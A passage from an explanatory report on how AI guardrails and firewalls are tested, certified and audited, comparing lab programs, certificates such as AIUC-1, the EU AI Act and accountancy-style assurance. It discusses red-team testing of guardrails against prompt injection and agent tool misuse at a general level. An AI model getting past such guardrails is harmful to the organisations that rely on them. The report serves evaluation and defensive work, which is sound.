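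Testers do use this freedom. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the record of another lab's test of Windows security software, lists eight products, but only two of the makers were participants. SecureIQLab likewise plans to buy software where necessary. This stops makers from avoiding a test by refusing to cooperate, but mistakes in setting up their products may be more likely to go unnoticed. Under the criteria AMTSO (2018) used to assess an earlier test, participants could audit their configuration and comment on their results, while other makers could only attach a comment on why they hadn't taken part.

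A tester also signs a list of promises. David Ellis, a vice president at SecureIQLab, promised for the lab to analyse all products fairly and equally, tell participants about any known imbalance in the test design, and disclose conflicts of interest and funding sources. The lab may charge for participation, but not for being a test subject under the standard. It says this test is self-funded, though product makers can later buy the right to use their results in marketing.

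If AMTSO finds that a published test followed the standard, it confirms the test as compliant. This is an attestation about the test's procedure. AMTSO states that its standard does not assure the accuracy of results, and that confirmation does not endorse the test or any product in it. A lab could notify every maker on time, treat them all equally, and disclose its funding, yet produce results that are nearly useless to buyers because its attacks are so old that every product stops them.

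A compliant test can also leave a tested product out of its report. In a 2025 test by MRG Effitas, the security company Trend Micro objected to the product the lab had tested and asked to be left out of the final report. AMTSO (2025) records that the lab agreed, under its own opt-out policy, and that the test was still compliant. The objection may well have been justified, but a buyer who read only the lab's list of products might not have known that another had been tested. SecureIQLab's labels would show that a product had been left out.

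SecureIQLab called the method "AMTSO-compliant" in *RSA CONFERENCE 2026*, a page advertising the program at a security conference. Testing hadn't started, so this was the lab's own declaration. AMTSO's public record of the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), gave a notice date of 23 March and a start date of 4 April, but as of June it showed no decision on compliance. Readers can check the status by searching for test TP193. The plan gives the number as TP158, which belongs to the lab's test of cloud firewalls.

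### What a score of 75% can mean

SecureIQLab scores each attack by whether the product blocked it and whether it logged it with enough detail for someone to investigate later. Doing both earns 100%. Blocking without a useful log earns 75%, logging without blocking earns 25%, and doing neither earns nothing.

It makes sense to reward logs, because if an attacker tries 500 prompts and the firewall blocks 499 without logging them, the bank has no warning that somebody is working on the one that will get through. But when blocking and logging are combined in one number, very different products can get the same score.

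If all attacks have equal weight, a firewall that lets no attacks through can get the same score as one that lets through a third of them. A firewall that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%. A firewall that blocks and logs two thirds of the attacks, and logs the rest without blocking them, also scores 75% (two thirds of 100 plus one third of 25).

The scale is equivalent to a simple formula:

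score = 75 × (share of attacks blocked) + 25 × (share of attacks logged)

The formula gives a range of possible blocking rates for each score. The rate is lowest if the product logs everything and highest if it logs as little as the score allows.

| Security score | Lowest possible share of attacks blocked | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.7% | 100% |
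| 99% | 98.7% | 100% |

The problem therefore shrinks as scores rise. At 99% the mixture hardly matters, but at 90% a product might let through no attacks or more than one in eight. Logging a successful attack might be nearly as good as blocking it if the chatbot only explains fees, because staff can correct the problem the next day. If the chatbot can move money, logging the attack may not prevent a theft.

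The bank could work out the blocking rate if the lab published the two shares separately. The lab promises to document which tests each product passed, partly passed and failed. But if "partly passed" covers both blocking without logging and logging without blocking, the bank still can't tell them apart.

The real scores will be harder to interpret than this example, because the lab plans to weight results by their "risk impact and enterprise relevance" but doesn't give the weights. A bank and a hospital would probably choose different weights, and neither can recalculate the score without results for each scenario. It's also unclear how the lab will score a product that blocks the same attack in seven out of ten attempts.

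The plan also doesn't explain how false positives affect the security score, since all four outcomes on the scale describe threats. A filter that blocked and logged every message would score 100% on the 24 attack scenarios. If the lab counted the eight false-positive scenarios equally and gave the filter no credit for them, it would still score 24 out of 32, again 75%, even though it would make the chatbot useless. The lab may well report false positives separately, as it has done in another program. Until it does, buyers can't assume that a high security score means few interruptions.

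The lab scores practicality separately, in six categories ranging from deployment to administration, using the same steps of 100, 75, 25 and 0%. These grades depend more on judgement than on counting. To get full marks for deployment, a product must work in the cloud, on a company's own servers and in a mixture of the two. A bank that runs everything in one cloud has no use for that flexibility, but a product without it would probably lose marks. Logging counts a second time here, in the categories for responding to incidents and investigating them. The lab plans to measure how much each product slows the chatbot down, but speed does not appear in any of the six scales.

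### The promise of assurance and the disclaimer

In the plan's introduction, SecureIQLab says the method will let organizations adopt AI security products with "confidence, clarity, and defensible assurance". On the plan's last pages, it disclaims every warranty, including any of fitness for a particular purpose or that the report is accurate, current or complete. It also holds readers solely responsible for assessing the report before they act on it.

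The disclaimer is about the report and isn't an admission that the firewalls may be unfit for use. In American sales law, a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose can arise when a seller knows what the buyer needs a product for and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement. SecureIQLab knows that buyers will use its results to choose firewalls, so it includes the disclaimer to keep that knowledge from creating a legal promise.

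The wording is common, and AMTSO attaches a very similar disclaimer to its own standard. The disclaimer is little evidence of how carefully the lab works. If the bank bought the top-scoring firewall and later learned that the lab had miscounted, the bank would bear most of any loss itself because, as far as the law allows, the lab gives no warranty and excludes liability for lost profits and most other damage.

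The assurance therefore consists entirely of evidence, and its usefulness depends on how much of that evidence the reader can check. The bank can check a good deal using the published scope, default settings and scoring steps, but the missing weights and unknown number of prompts limit what it can check. Even with that information, the bank would have to judge for itself how similar its chatbot is to the lab's applications.

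### How the NSS Labs program differs

The other program announced in March comes from NSS Labs, with the test-equipment company Keysight as its lead partner. NSS Labs (2026) first described a method with seven dimensions: malicious inputs, risky outputs, resilience, accuracy in enforcing policies, the security of agents and their tools, logging and auditing, and speed at scale. By late April, NSS Labs (2026) had added an eighth, integration with different models, and was asking companies and makers for comments until 15 May.

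Agents are a main subject of this program, so it should be more useful to the bank whose chatbot can move money. It is also meant to include hundreds of thousands of attack variations. But a computer can easily produce a thousand versions of one prompt by changing the wording or the encoding, and a firewall might stop or miss all of them depending on whether it recognizes the underlying trick. The number of distinct tricks would therefore be more informative than the number of variations.

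NSS Labs doesn't give makers full access to its test cases in advance, so that they can't prepare their products for the test. This matters because the most accurate guardrail in Young's study did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. SecureIQLab also limits what makers see. It publishes the objectives of its scenarios but not the prompts, and it offers further details on request but doesn't say how much they would reveal. Neither program can keep its attacks secret for long if makers may examine the evidence in a dispute. Once its attacks were revealed, a lab would need new ones for the next round, which would make scores from the two rounds hard to compare.

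The programs also differ in how they handle variation among products. SecureIQLab starts from one list of scenarios, but makers may opt out of some areas if they declare it beforehand and the report discloses it. NSS Labs tests each product on the features its maker has publicly documented. It aims to help companies combine products that cover each other's gaps, rather than to name a single winner.

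This is fair to specialized products. A firewall that only claims to stop prompt injection shouldn't fail because it can't supervise agents. But a maker could then improve its results by documenting fewer features, so buyers need to see the untested features as clearly as the scores. NCSC's assessments have the same problem, because the maker can propose different claims for its product.

Makers have also helped shape the thinking behind the tests. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that NSS Labs published a white paper on testing guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5 and AWS both sell guardrails. Their engineers know how these products fail, which is useful to a tester, but the companies also have an interest in which failures the tests count.

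### Results so far

By early December 2026, neither program appeared to have published any results. SecureIQLab had planned to publish on 20 July, in time for the Black Hat security conference, and hasn't publicly explained the delay. A delay wouldn't be unusual for the lab, which tested 12 cloud firewalls between July and October 2025 and released the comparison the following March (SecureIQLab, 2026). After a wait that long, the AI firewall results could describe products their makers have since changed.

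SecureIQLab has published results from a related program, an August 2026 comparison of 12 products that protect web applications. For the first time, the comparison included some attacks on language models. Nine of the 12 products scored 100% against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. A buyer can't use these scores to choose among the top nine, and the perfect scores suggest that much of this part of the test was easy for those products. The lab left the language-model results out of its overall security score, so a buyer who looked only at that score could miss the 35% result.

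False positives varied even more. The lab sent each product the same 1,452 harmless web requests. Four products blocked none of them, half blocked nine or fewer, and the worst blocked 275, or 18.9%. Publishing these results shows that the lab can measure false positives and is willing to report bad ones. But the figures cover only ordinary web requests, so they don't indicate how AI firewalls would treat a chatbot's customers. The lab scored 35 harmless language-model requests separately.

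F5 hired SecureIQLab for a separate test of its AI firewall, AI Guardrails, and says it had no part in designing or running the test. According to F5 (2026), the product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attacks, or 98.36%. It stopped 99.33% of prompt injections and 99.01% of attempts to extract sensitive data. F5's announcement gives no false positive rate for this test.

F5 is on the list for the comparative program, but this score won't be directly comparable with the program's scores. This score counts only blocked attacks, while the program also counts logs. With every attack weighted equally, the same performance would score about 73.8% on the program's scale if the product had logged nothing and 98.8% if it had logged everything.

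In a second test by the lab, F5 combined AI Guardrails with its web-application firewall. F5 reports that the web firewall alone stopped 19% of attacks on language models and that adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. Comparing results with and without the guardrail is a good way to isolate its contribution, and the comparative program could do the same. The combination stopped 95% of prompt injections, compared with 99.33% for AI Guardrails alone in the first test, so the share that got through was about seven times as high. F5 doesn't explain the difference, but the two tests used different sets of attacks.

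## The case for certifying against a standard

Suppose 200 organizations are considering the same guardrail, and each would need an expert to spend two days on a detailed test report. That is 400 days of expert work, and a small charity may have no expert. A certifier checks the evidence against published requirements once and gives a yes or no that all 200 can use. They can also roughly compare products, because every certified guardrail has met the same requirements.

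Certification also requires someone to decide whether a product is good enough. A laboratory can simply report that a guardrail caught 91% of attacks, but a certifier has to judge whether that is sufficient and defend the judgment if the product later fails. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if an update makes the guardrail worse, and the maker can appeal if the certifier turns its product down.

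Certification also includes a check on the certifier. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) explains that a certifier typically needs accreditation from a national body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, to offer legitimate certificates. It argues that AI needs this kind of system. The group that wrote it included academics, companies and nonprofits. Some members came from Ernst & Young and other firms that sell audits, so they stood to gain from more certification.

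Contracts, insurance policies and laws can easily refer to a certificate. The bank could require its supplier to hold one and end the contract if the certifier withdrew it. A clause about the findings of an 80-page test report would be much harder to write. Insurers have begun to use certificates in this way. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained insurance for them along with a certificate called AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

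Requiring certification by law is more controversial. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, accepts that a sufficiently rigorous and independent voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market and make companies compete on trustworthiness. But NTIA also reports the concern that compulsory certification before release would favour established companies. A two-person company with a good new guardrail might not be able to afford a process that AWS certainly could.

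### From application to withdrawal

ISO/IEC's 2012 rules for product certifiers, which also contain the makers' duties described earlier, list the steps in the process. The table applies these steps to an imaginary scheme for guardrails and compares them with an ordinary test report.

| Step | What would happen to the guardrail | Does a test report include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The scheme publishes its requirements, such as catching 90% of a set of attacks | It gives a test method, but not necessarily a pass mark |
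| Application | The maker names the product and version, and the certifier checks that it has the skills to assess them | Not always, since a lab can buy a product and test it uninvited |
| Evaluation | Testers attack the guardrail, send it harmless messages and collect any other evidence the scheme requires | Yes |
| Decision | Somebody who took no part in the evaluation decides whether the guardrail meets the requirements | No |
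| Certificate and mark | The certifier issues a certificate with a stated scope, and the maker may display a mark | No |
| Surveillance | The certifier checks again while the certificate lasts | Only if the lab repeats the test |
| Suspension and withdrawal | The certifier acts if the guardrail no longer meets the requirements | No |
| Appeal | Somebody not involved in the original decision reconsiders it | Sometimes the maker can dispute the results |

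The application fixes what the certifier will examine. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), from an American charity that writes audit rules for AI, has a separate process for determining the "target of evaluation". For a guardrail, the target could be the classifier alone or the classifier with the software that acts on its labels. A certificate for the classifier alone would be of limited use to the bank, which is buying the classifier and software together.

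ISO/IEC separate the certification decision from the evaluation because evaluators can become attached to a result. A tester who has spent six weeks with the maker's engineers may find it hard to fail their product, or may have stopped noticing a gap in the evidence. The person who decides sees only the file and can send it back. This safeguard is modest, since both people usually work for the same certifier, but a laboratory that publishes its own measurements is not required to have it.

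The biggest practical difference comes after the certificate is issued. If a product changes, a lab can't withdraw an accurate test report, since the report is still true of the old version. The report becomes less relevant, but nobody has a duty to tell the buyer. A certifier that learns of the change has to decide whether the certificate is still valid. Not every scheme includes surveillance, but ISO/IEC require it if the maker is allowed to keep putting the certifier's mark on its products.

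### What the existing schemes certify

Several existing certificates have "AI" in their names but cover quite different things, and a guardrail maker might show the bank any of them.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, involves no product testing, but it has the most developed system of oversight. A certificate lasts three years, with lighter surveillance audits after the first and second years, according to StartISO's online course *Maintaining Compliance*. The American audit firm Schellman was the first certifier ANAB accredited for this work, according to two of its staff, Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*.

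Since July 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for these certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for management-system certifiers, according to Estonia's standards body (EVS, 2025). ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, says auditors need skills in AI, auditing, ethics, law and the client's industry. The standard also covers independence and confidentiality. BSI states that certifiers must now comply with it.

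All of this makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more likely to be accurate, but no more informative about how many attacks a guardrail catches.

HITRUST, an American organization that certifies information security, presents its own AI certificate as the answer to this problem. *Understanding The Difference Between AI Security Assurance and AI Governance* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of good governance, and HITRUST's scheme as an evaluation of whether security controls are implemented, tested and effective. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a limit on who can change the guardrail's rules.

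That is closer to the product, but a control can be a procedure. In a draft requirement on evaluating the security of AI systems, HITRUST has assessors examine the company's policies and check how often it followed its process for handling the problems it found. A company that regularly attacks its own chatbot and fixes what it finds should do well. The bank would learn that the company does this, but not how many attacks still get through.

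HITRUST also advertises that 99.41% of certified environments have had no breach, and calls its certification the only one "proven to work". The figure can't support that claim without a comparison. Most organizations probably avoid a breach in any given year, and those that pay for a demanding certificate may have been more careful to begin with. It is also unclear from the advertisement whether any of the breaches, or the breaches avoided, involved AI.

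### AIUC-1 and the agent as a whole

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the bank wants, because it covers a particular AI agent and includes attacks on it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors assess the controls and AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews everything and issues the certificate.

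An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the AI agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents. The certificate normally covers named products, not the whole company. Fin advises buyers to ask for the full audit report, which includes the test results, instead of relying on the badge.

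The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements. Six call for third-party tests at least once a quarter, covering adversarial attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, risks that the customer has defined, invented facts, and misuse of tools. The scope tests could be particularly useful to the bank. If investment advice is outside its chatbot's scope, the testers can try to make the chatbot give it, whereas SecureIQLab's default settings would probably leave that rule untested.

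One of the 51 requirements, on guardrails, calls for "real-time input filtering using automated moderation tools". AIUC's guidance has the company set its own thresholds according to the risk, with no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. AIUC also lists measuring the filter's errors as something a company "may" do rather than "should" do. Since AIUC tests the agent as a whole, the model's own refusals could hide a mediocre guardrail.

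AIUC acknowledges some of these limits. It argues that "certification" and "assurance" shouldn't be synonyms, because a certificate indicates conformity with criteria, while assurance about a deployment depends on whether the controls suit that use and work there. This definition of "assurance" is narrower than ISO's or the British government's, but the warning is sound. If the bank buys a certified agent and then connects it to its payment system, neither the auditors nor the testers have seen the connected system. AIUC recommends that banks check each use themselves, whatever certificates their suppliers hold.

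AIUC-1 has weaker oversight than ISO/IEC 42001 because, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out, AIUC accredits its own auditors. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the maker has considerable freedom to choose what to certify. The auditors are established firms. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the others.

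BSI also audits for AIUC-1. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the service by mentioning BSI's three accreditations from national bodies, but those are for ISO/IEC 42001. They are evidence that BSI is a competent auditor, but they don't mean that any national body has examined AIUC-1.

Another difficulty is that AIUC helps applicants prepare. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes how AIUC's team looks for gaps in a company's controls and works with the company to close them, before AIUC runs the tests and the auditor does the final audit. This help will often make the agent safer, but ISO/IEC's rules bar a product certifier from advising the maker on its product, since the certifier would then be judging its own advice. Using an outside auditor reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because AIUC still does the testing and makes the final decision on the certificate.

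The table shows what the bank could conclude if a supplier held each certificate.

| Certificate | What it covers | What the bank learns about the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization's system for managing AI | The maker has procedures for running its AI work |
| HITRUST | Security controls for AI systems | The maker has put certain protections in place and had them assessed |
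| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the controls around it | The agent has an input filter, and the agent as a whole has been through attack tests |

None of these certificates depends on how well the guardrail itself separates attacks from harmless messages. Ordinary security software gives the best idea of how a certificate based on that might work.

### A certificate with a threshold

AV-Comparatives, a testing lab in Innsbruck, Austria, certifies endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a company's computers for signs of an intruder. Like a guardrail, EDR software involves a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

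AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), the report on Bitdefender's product, describes a 14-step attack that the lab carried out in March 2026. The attack began with a malicious link in an email and went on to steal login details, take over a file server and give the intruder more privileges. The lab turned off blocking in each product, because a product that stopped the first step would have given no information about the other 13. The products' makers could check the configuration but didn't know which attacks to expect.

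A product earned credit for a step if it raised an alert, or if it merely recorded enough data for an analyst to find the activity later. The lab also ran five harmless scenarios, such as routine administrative work, to see whether the product would raise an alarm. To earn a certificate, a product had to do three things:

- make at least two thirds of the attack steps visible, through alerts or recorded data
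- connect events from different stages, so that an analyst could reconstruct the attack
- raise alerts in no more than three of the five harmless scenarios

A product needed at least ten of the 14 steps to meet the two-thirds threshold. Bitdefender's product recorded all 14, raised alerts for 11 of them and gave a false alarm in one harmless scenario. It was the only certified product to record every step, according to Bitdefender (2026), and no other raised alerts for more than 11.

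Nine products received the certificate, from Bitdefender, ESET, Fortinet, G Data, Genian, Kaspersky, ManageEngine, Palo Alto Networks and Sangfor. In its press release, AV-Comparatives (2026) promised results with "no room for interpretation", but the list of names doesn't show how well each product performed. A product that recorded ten steps, raised no alerts during the attack and gave false alarms in three of the five harmless scenarios would have met both numerical criteria. If it also connected the events well enough, it would have received the same certificate as Bitdefender's product. There's no reason to think any of the nine was that bad, but a buyer can't rule it out from the certificate alone.

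The lab also publishes a report on each certified product. Bitdefender's runs to about 80 pages and gives results for every step, which partly answers the complaint that a pass mark hides the details. The charity can use the list, and the bank's security team can read the report and apply a stricter pass mark of its own.

AV-Comparatives lists only certified products and gives the other makers private feedback, so details about the products that failed aren't public. It says that a large number of products took part in 2026 but doesn't give the number. *EDR Detection Validation 2025* (2025), its report on the previous round, did give the numbers: the lab tested seven products and certified four.

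The number of products tested matters to a buyer whose preferred product isn't on the list. If ten products entered in 2026, only one failed, and a missing product most likely never took part. If 25 entered, 16 failed, and its absence is a bad sign. Keeping failures private also helps, because makers are more willing to enter a difficult test and can use the feedback to improve. The lab could publish the number tested and still keep most of that benefit.

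Products do fail these tests. AV-Comparatives also certifies software for industrial computers that have no internet connection. According to its *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026), a product had to stop all five kinds of attack and let one legitimate update through, and two products succeeded. In a related program for products that need an internet connection to decide what to trust, none of the products submitted earned a certificate.

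The industrial certificate would be a good model for certifying guardrails. It is designed for a particular environment, so its requirements can be strict where that environment is dangerous. Testing with a legitimate update also exposes any product that achieves perfect security by blocking everything. The lab limits the certificate to the version and configuration it tested, and warns that other settings may give different results.

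AV-Comparatives is less careful in *Empowering Cybersecurity Through Independent, Scientific Testing*, a page addressed partly to makers. It describes its certificates there as evidence that a maker "continuously strives to improve its product", which a test of one version in one month can't show. It also promises that certified products meet "industry-accepted standards", although it writes its own criteria.

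### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A law can make certification compulsory, and the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent example for AI. *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, by the security company Synack, explains that a company needs a conformity assessment before it may sell an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. The assessment often doesn't involve an outside body.

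One of the Act's two groups of high-risk systems consists of listed uses, such as hiring, grading students, deciding who gets credit, and identifying people by their faces. For nearly all of these, Article 43 lets the maker do its own assessment. The maker checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party declaration, so the mark doesn't show that a third party has certified the system.

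Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied European standards or specifications that officially correspond to the Act's requirements. If those don't exist, or the maker has applied only part of them, it needs an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.

The second group is AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that already have their own EU safety laws. This AI goes through the assessment that the product's law requires, and the Act classes it as high-risk only if that law calls for an outside assessor.

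When a notified body does issue a certificate, the certificate has most of the features that supporters of certification want. It lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for regulated products. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the maker doesn't correct the problem, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, and there must be a way to appeal. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

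None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

A guardrail sold on its own, such as a filter that protects a customer-service chatbot from prompt injection, will usually fall outside these rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or an AI system that fulfils a safety function, which seems to cover guardrails. But a safety component is high-risk only in certain settings, mainly in products with their own safety laws and in the running of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble excludes components that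 serve only cybersecurity.

The guardrail can still be assessed as part of another company's system. If the bank builds a system that decides who gets a loan, that system is high-risk, and the Act requires it to resist manipulation. The bank might use a guardrail to help meet this requirement. It would then have to assess the system with the guardrail in it, and the Act requires a written agreement under which the guardrail's maker supplies the information and technical access the bank needs.

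A certificate could save some of this work. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an officially recognized EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. A test report without a decision can't easily provide this kind of legal shortcut. However, the presumption applies to certificates for the high-risk system, so a separate certificate for the guardrail would only be supporting evidence.

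### Certifying before there is an agreed pass mark

The main objection to certifying guardrails is that no settled standard specifies how well they must perform. AIUC-1 requires an input filter but doesn't specify how many attacks it should catch. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors check that a model's maker filters inputs and outputs, has people attack the filters regularly, and tracks how well they work, but the guidelines don't set a target figure either.

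A certifier that set the mark at 90% now would therefore be guessing. If the mark were too low, makers of weak products could advertise a certificate. If it were too high, makers might reach it by blocking far more harmless messages, unless the scheme also limited how many of those they could block.

Supporters reply that certification schemes mature through use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group accepts that the standards have gaps, but argues that certifiers can start with existing risk-management methods and improve on them. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies won't invest in standards, auditors and tests until they see some demand for certificates. Zeltser, who is much more sceptical about AIUC-1, agrees that a new certification starts as a claim and becomes credible over several cycles, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask.

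Some assurance programs revise their tests and standards over time. AV-Comparatives piloted its EDR test in 2025 and used a 12-step attack in that year's main round, then a 14-step attack in 2026. So far it has measured false alarms only in separate harmless scenarios, but from 2027 it may also count those that occur during the attack. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and in early 2026 it merged two requirements into others that overlapped with them.

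These examples show that schemes change, but they don't show that certified products get better. Long use doesn't guarantee a scheme's success either, since Britain's NCSC had run its certification scheme for about nine years when its plan to phase it out became public. Certifiers can correct a scheme's mistakes only if they hear about them. ISO/IEC's rules help a little by requiring makers to record complaints about certified products and show them to the certifier on request. Insurance might help more. AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would cost their own company money, and they would also learn from each claim something that the tests had missed.

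If a standard changes often, two guardrails certified a year apart may have the same certificate but have met different requirements. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), found that in cyber security a more detailed certificate tends to stay relevant for a shorter time. A certificate for guardrails would need a detailed standard, because the bank would learn nothing about prompt injection from a vague one. The certificate would therefore probably need an early expiry date.

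Experience can also settle only some of the questions. After a few rounds, a certifier should know which attacks separate good guardrails from bad ones and what detection rate makers can achieve, but it won't know how many harmless messages are worth blocking to stop one more attack. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group makes a similar point about AI standards in general. It wants governments to set the objectives because it thinks standards committees aren't the right place to decide what society should aim for.

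A government is unlikely to set a false-positive rate for bank chatbots, but a scheme could offer different certificates for different uses instead of setting one standard for all, as AV-Comparatives does for industrial computers. A certificate for chatbots that can move money might require a guardrail to catch 99% of a set of attacks and allow it to wrongly block up to 5% of harmless messages. A certificate for chatbots that only give information might accept a catch rate of 85% if the guardrail wrongly blocked no more than 0.2%. Buyers could then compare products within each group.

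Every additional certificate costs money to develop, though, and fewer makers will apply for each one. Certifiers may not take that risk without a sign of demand, which buyers are well placed to give. If a dozen banks agreed on the figures they needed and wrote them into their contracts, a certifier would have its criteria and makers would have a reason to apply.

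## The case for an auditor's opinion on a stated claim

A certifier needs a pass mark, and nobody has settled one for guardrails. A maker can instead state what its guardrail does and ask an independent auditor for a signed opinion on whether the statement is true. Supporters of this approach want a trained outsider to start from the test results, judge whether the tests were suitable, look for evidence against the claim, and take responsibility for a conclusion that others can rely on.

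A maker might claim that version 4.2 of its guardrail, in its default settings, blocks at least 95% of prompt injections and wrongly blocks no more than 1% of harmless banking messages, in each of five languages. The auditor checks whether those figures are trustworthy, so buyers don't have to. Each buyer can then decide for itself whether 95% is good enough, which takes less expertise.

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that accountants worked out how to provide this kind of assurance decades ago. Brown runs BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems under the accountancy standard he recommends, so he would benefit if others adopted it. He worries that people who design AI assurance are reinventing existing rules on independence, evidence and reports. He thinks what's missing is the criteria, or benchmarks for measuring how an AI system behaves.

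Brown's main example is the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest online platforms to have independent audits. By Brown's account, the European Commission modelled the audits on the accountancy standard after lobbying in which BABL took part. The large accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks. But they had hardly any criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown takes this as proof that the framework works, but it is at least as good evidence of how much is missing, because the bank mainly wants to know how its guardrail behaves.

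### The parts of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything except historical financial information, so it could apply to a guardrail. The auditor gathers enough evidence to give a conclusion that increases other people's confidence in the information being assessed. The auditor need not be an accountant but must follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants.

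The table applies the standard's main terms to the maker's claim.

| Term | Meaning | In the guardrail example |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying subject matter | What somebody measures | How the guardrail treats attacks and harmless messages |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for measuring it | Which messages to send, what counts as a block, and how to calculate the rates |
| Subject matter information | The result of the measurement | The claimed rates of 95% and 1% |
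| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the subject matter | The maker |
| Measurer or evaluator | Whoever applies the criteria | The maker, or a laboratory it hires |
| Engaging party | Whoever hires the auditor | The maker, the bank or a regulator |
| Intended users | The people the auditor expects to use the report | The bank and other buyers |

In an attestation engagement, someone else measures the guardrail and the auditor gives an opinion on the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor also does the measuring. Accountants use "attestation" differently from ISO/IEC, which uses it for any statement that requirements are met. A direct engagement is much like a laboratory test, except that the auditor must also reach a conclusion.

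Accountants also offer a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks and the accountant reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. This is close to a test report without a pass mark. In an assurance engagement, the auditor chooses the checks and has to add more if something looks wrong. If a few of the Polish attacks get through unexpectedly, the auditor has to investigate further, even if the plan called for only 20 Polish prompts.

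The auditor must first decide whether the criteria are suitable. According to the IAASB, criteria should help users make decisions, leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions, give consistent results when different auditors apply them, be free from bias, and be understandable. Users must also have access to the criteria. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, the auditor normally has to turn the job down.

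Some of the advertised figures described earlier, such as AWS's "up to 88%" and Lakera's false positive rate given on its own, would probably fail this check. An auditor could require both companies to state a more useful claim before testing started.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the maker's claim is fairly stated in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the claim is materially wrong.

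The second wording can describe very different amounts of work. An auditor who sent the guardrail 50 attacks and one who sent it 50,000 could both truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. The IAASB therefore requires the work to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. The auditor must also summarize the work in the report and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Limited assurance can still be anything from just above trivial to just below reasonable, and the auditor decides where in that range to aim, so the bank would learn more from the summary of the work than from the word "limited".

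An auditor who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. Otherwise a maker with poor records could ask for the weaker report.

Both conclusions also depend on what is "material", meaning big enough to affect users' decisions. If the maker claims its tool blocks 95% of attacks and the auditor measures 94%, that one-point difference means a fifth more attacks get through than claimed (6% instead of 5%). Buyers may disagree about whether that matters, but the IAASB leaves it to the auditor's judgment.

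### The four kinds of opinion

An unmodified opinion means the auditor found nothing materially wrong. The auditor can also agree with part of the claim, reject it, or decline to give an opinion. The examples below use the claim about version 4.2.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The claim is right in all material respects | The guardrail meets both rates in all five languages |
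| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it doesn't undermine the whole claim | The claim holds except for Polish, in which the guardrail catches only 82% of attacks |
| Adverse | The claim is materially wrong, and the problem is pervasive | The guardrail catches about 70% of attacks in every language |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The maker didn't record which version it tested and won't let the auditor repeat the tests |

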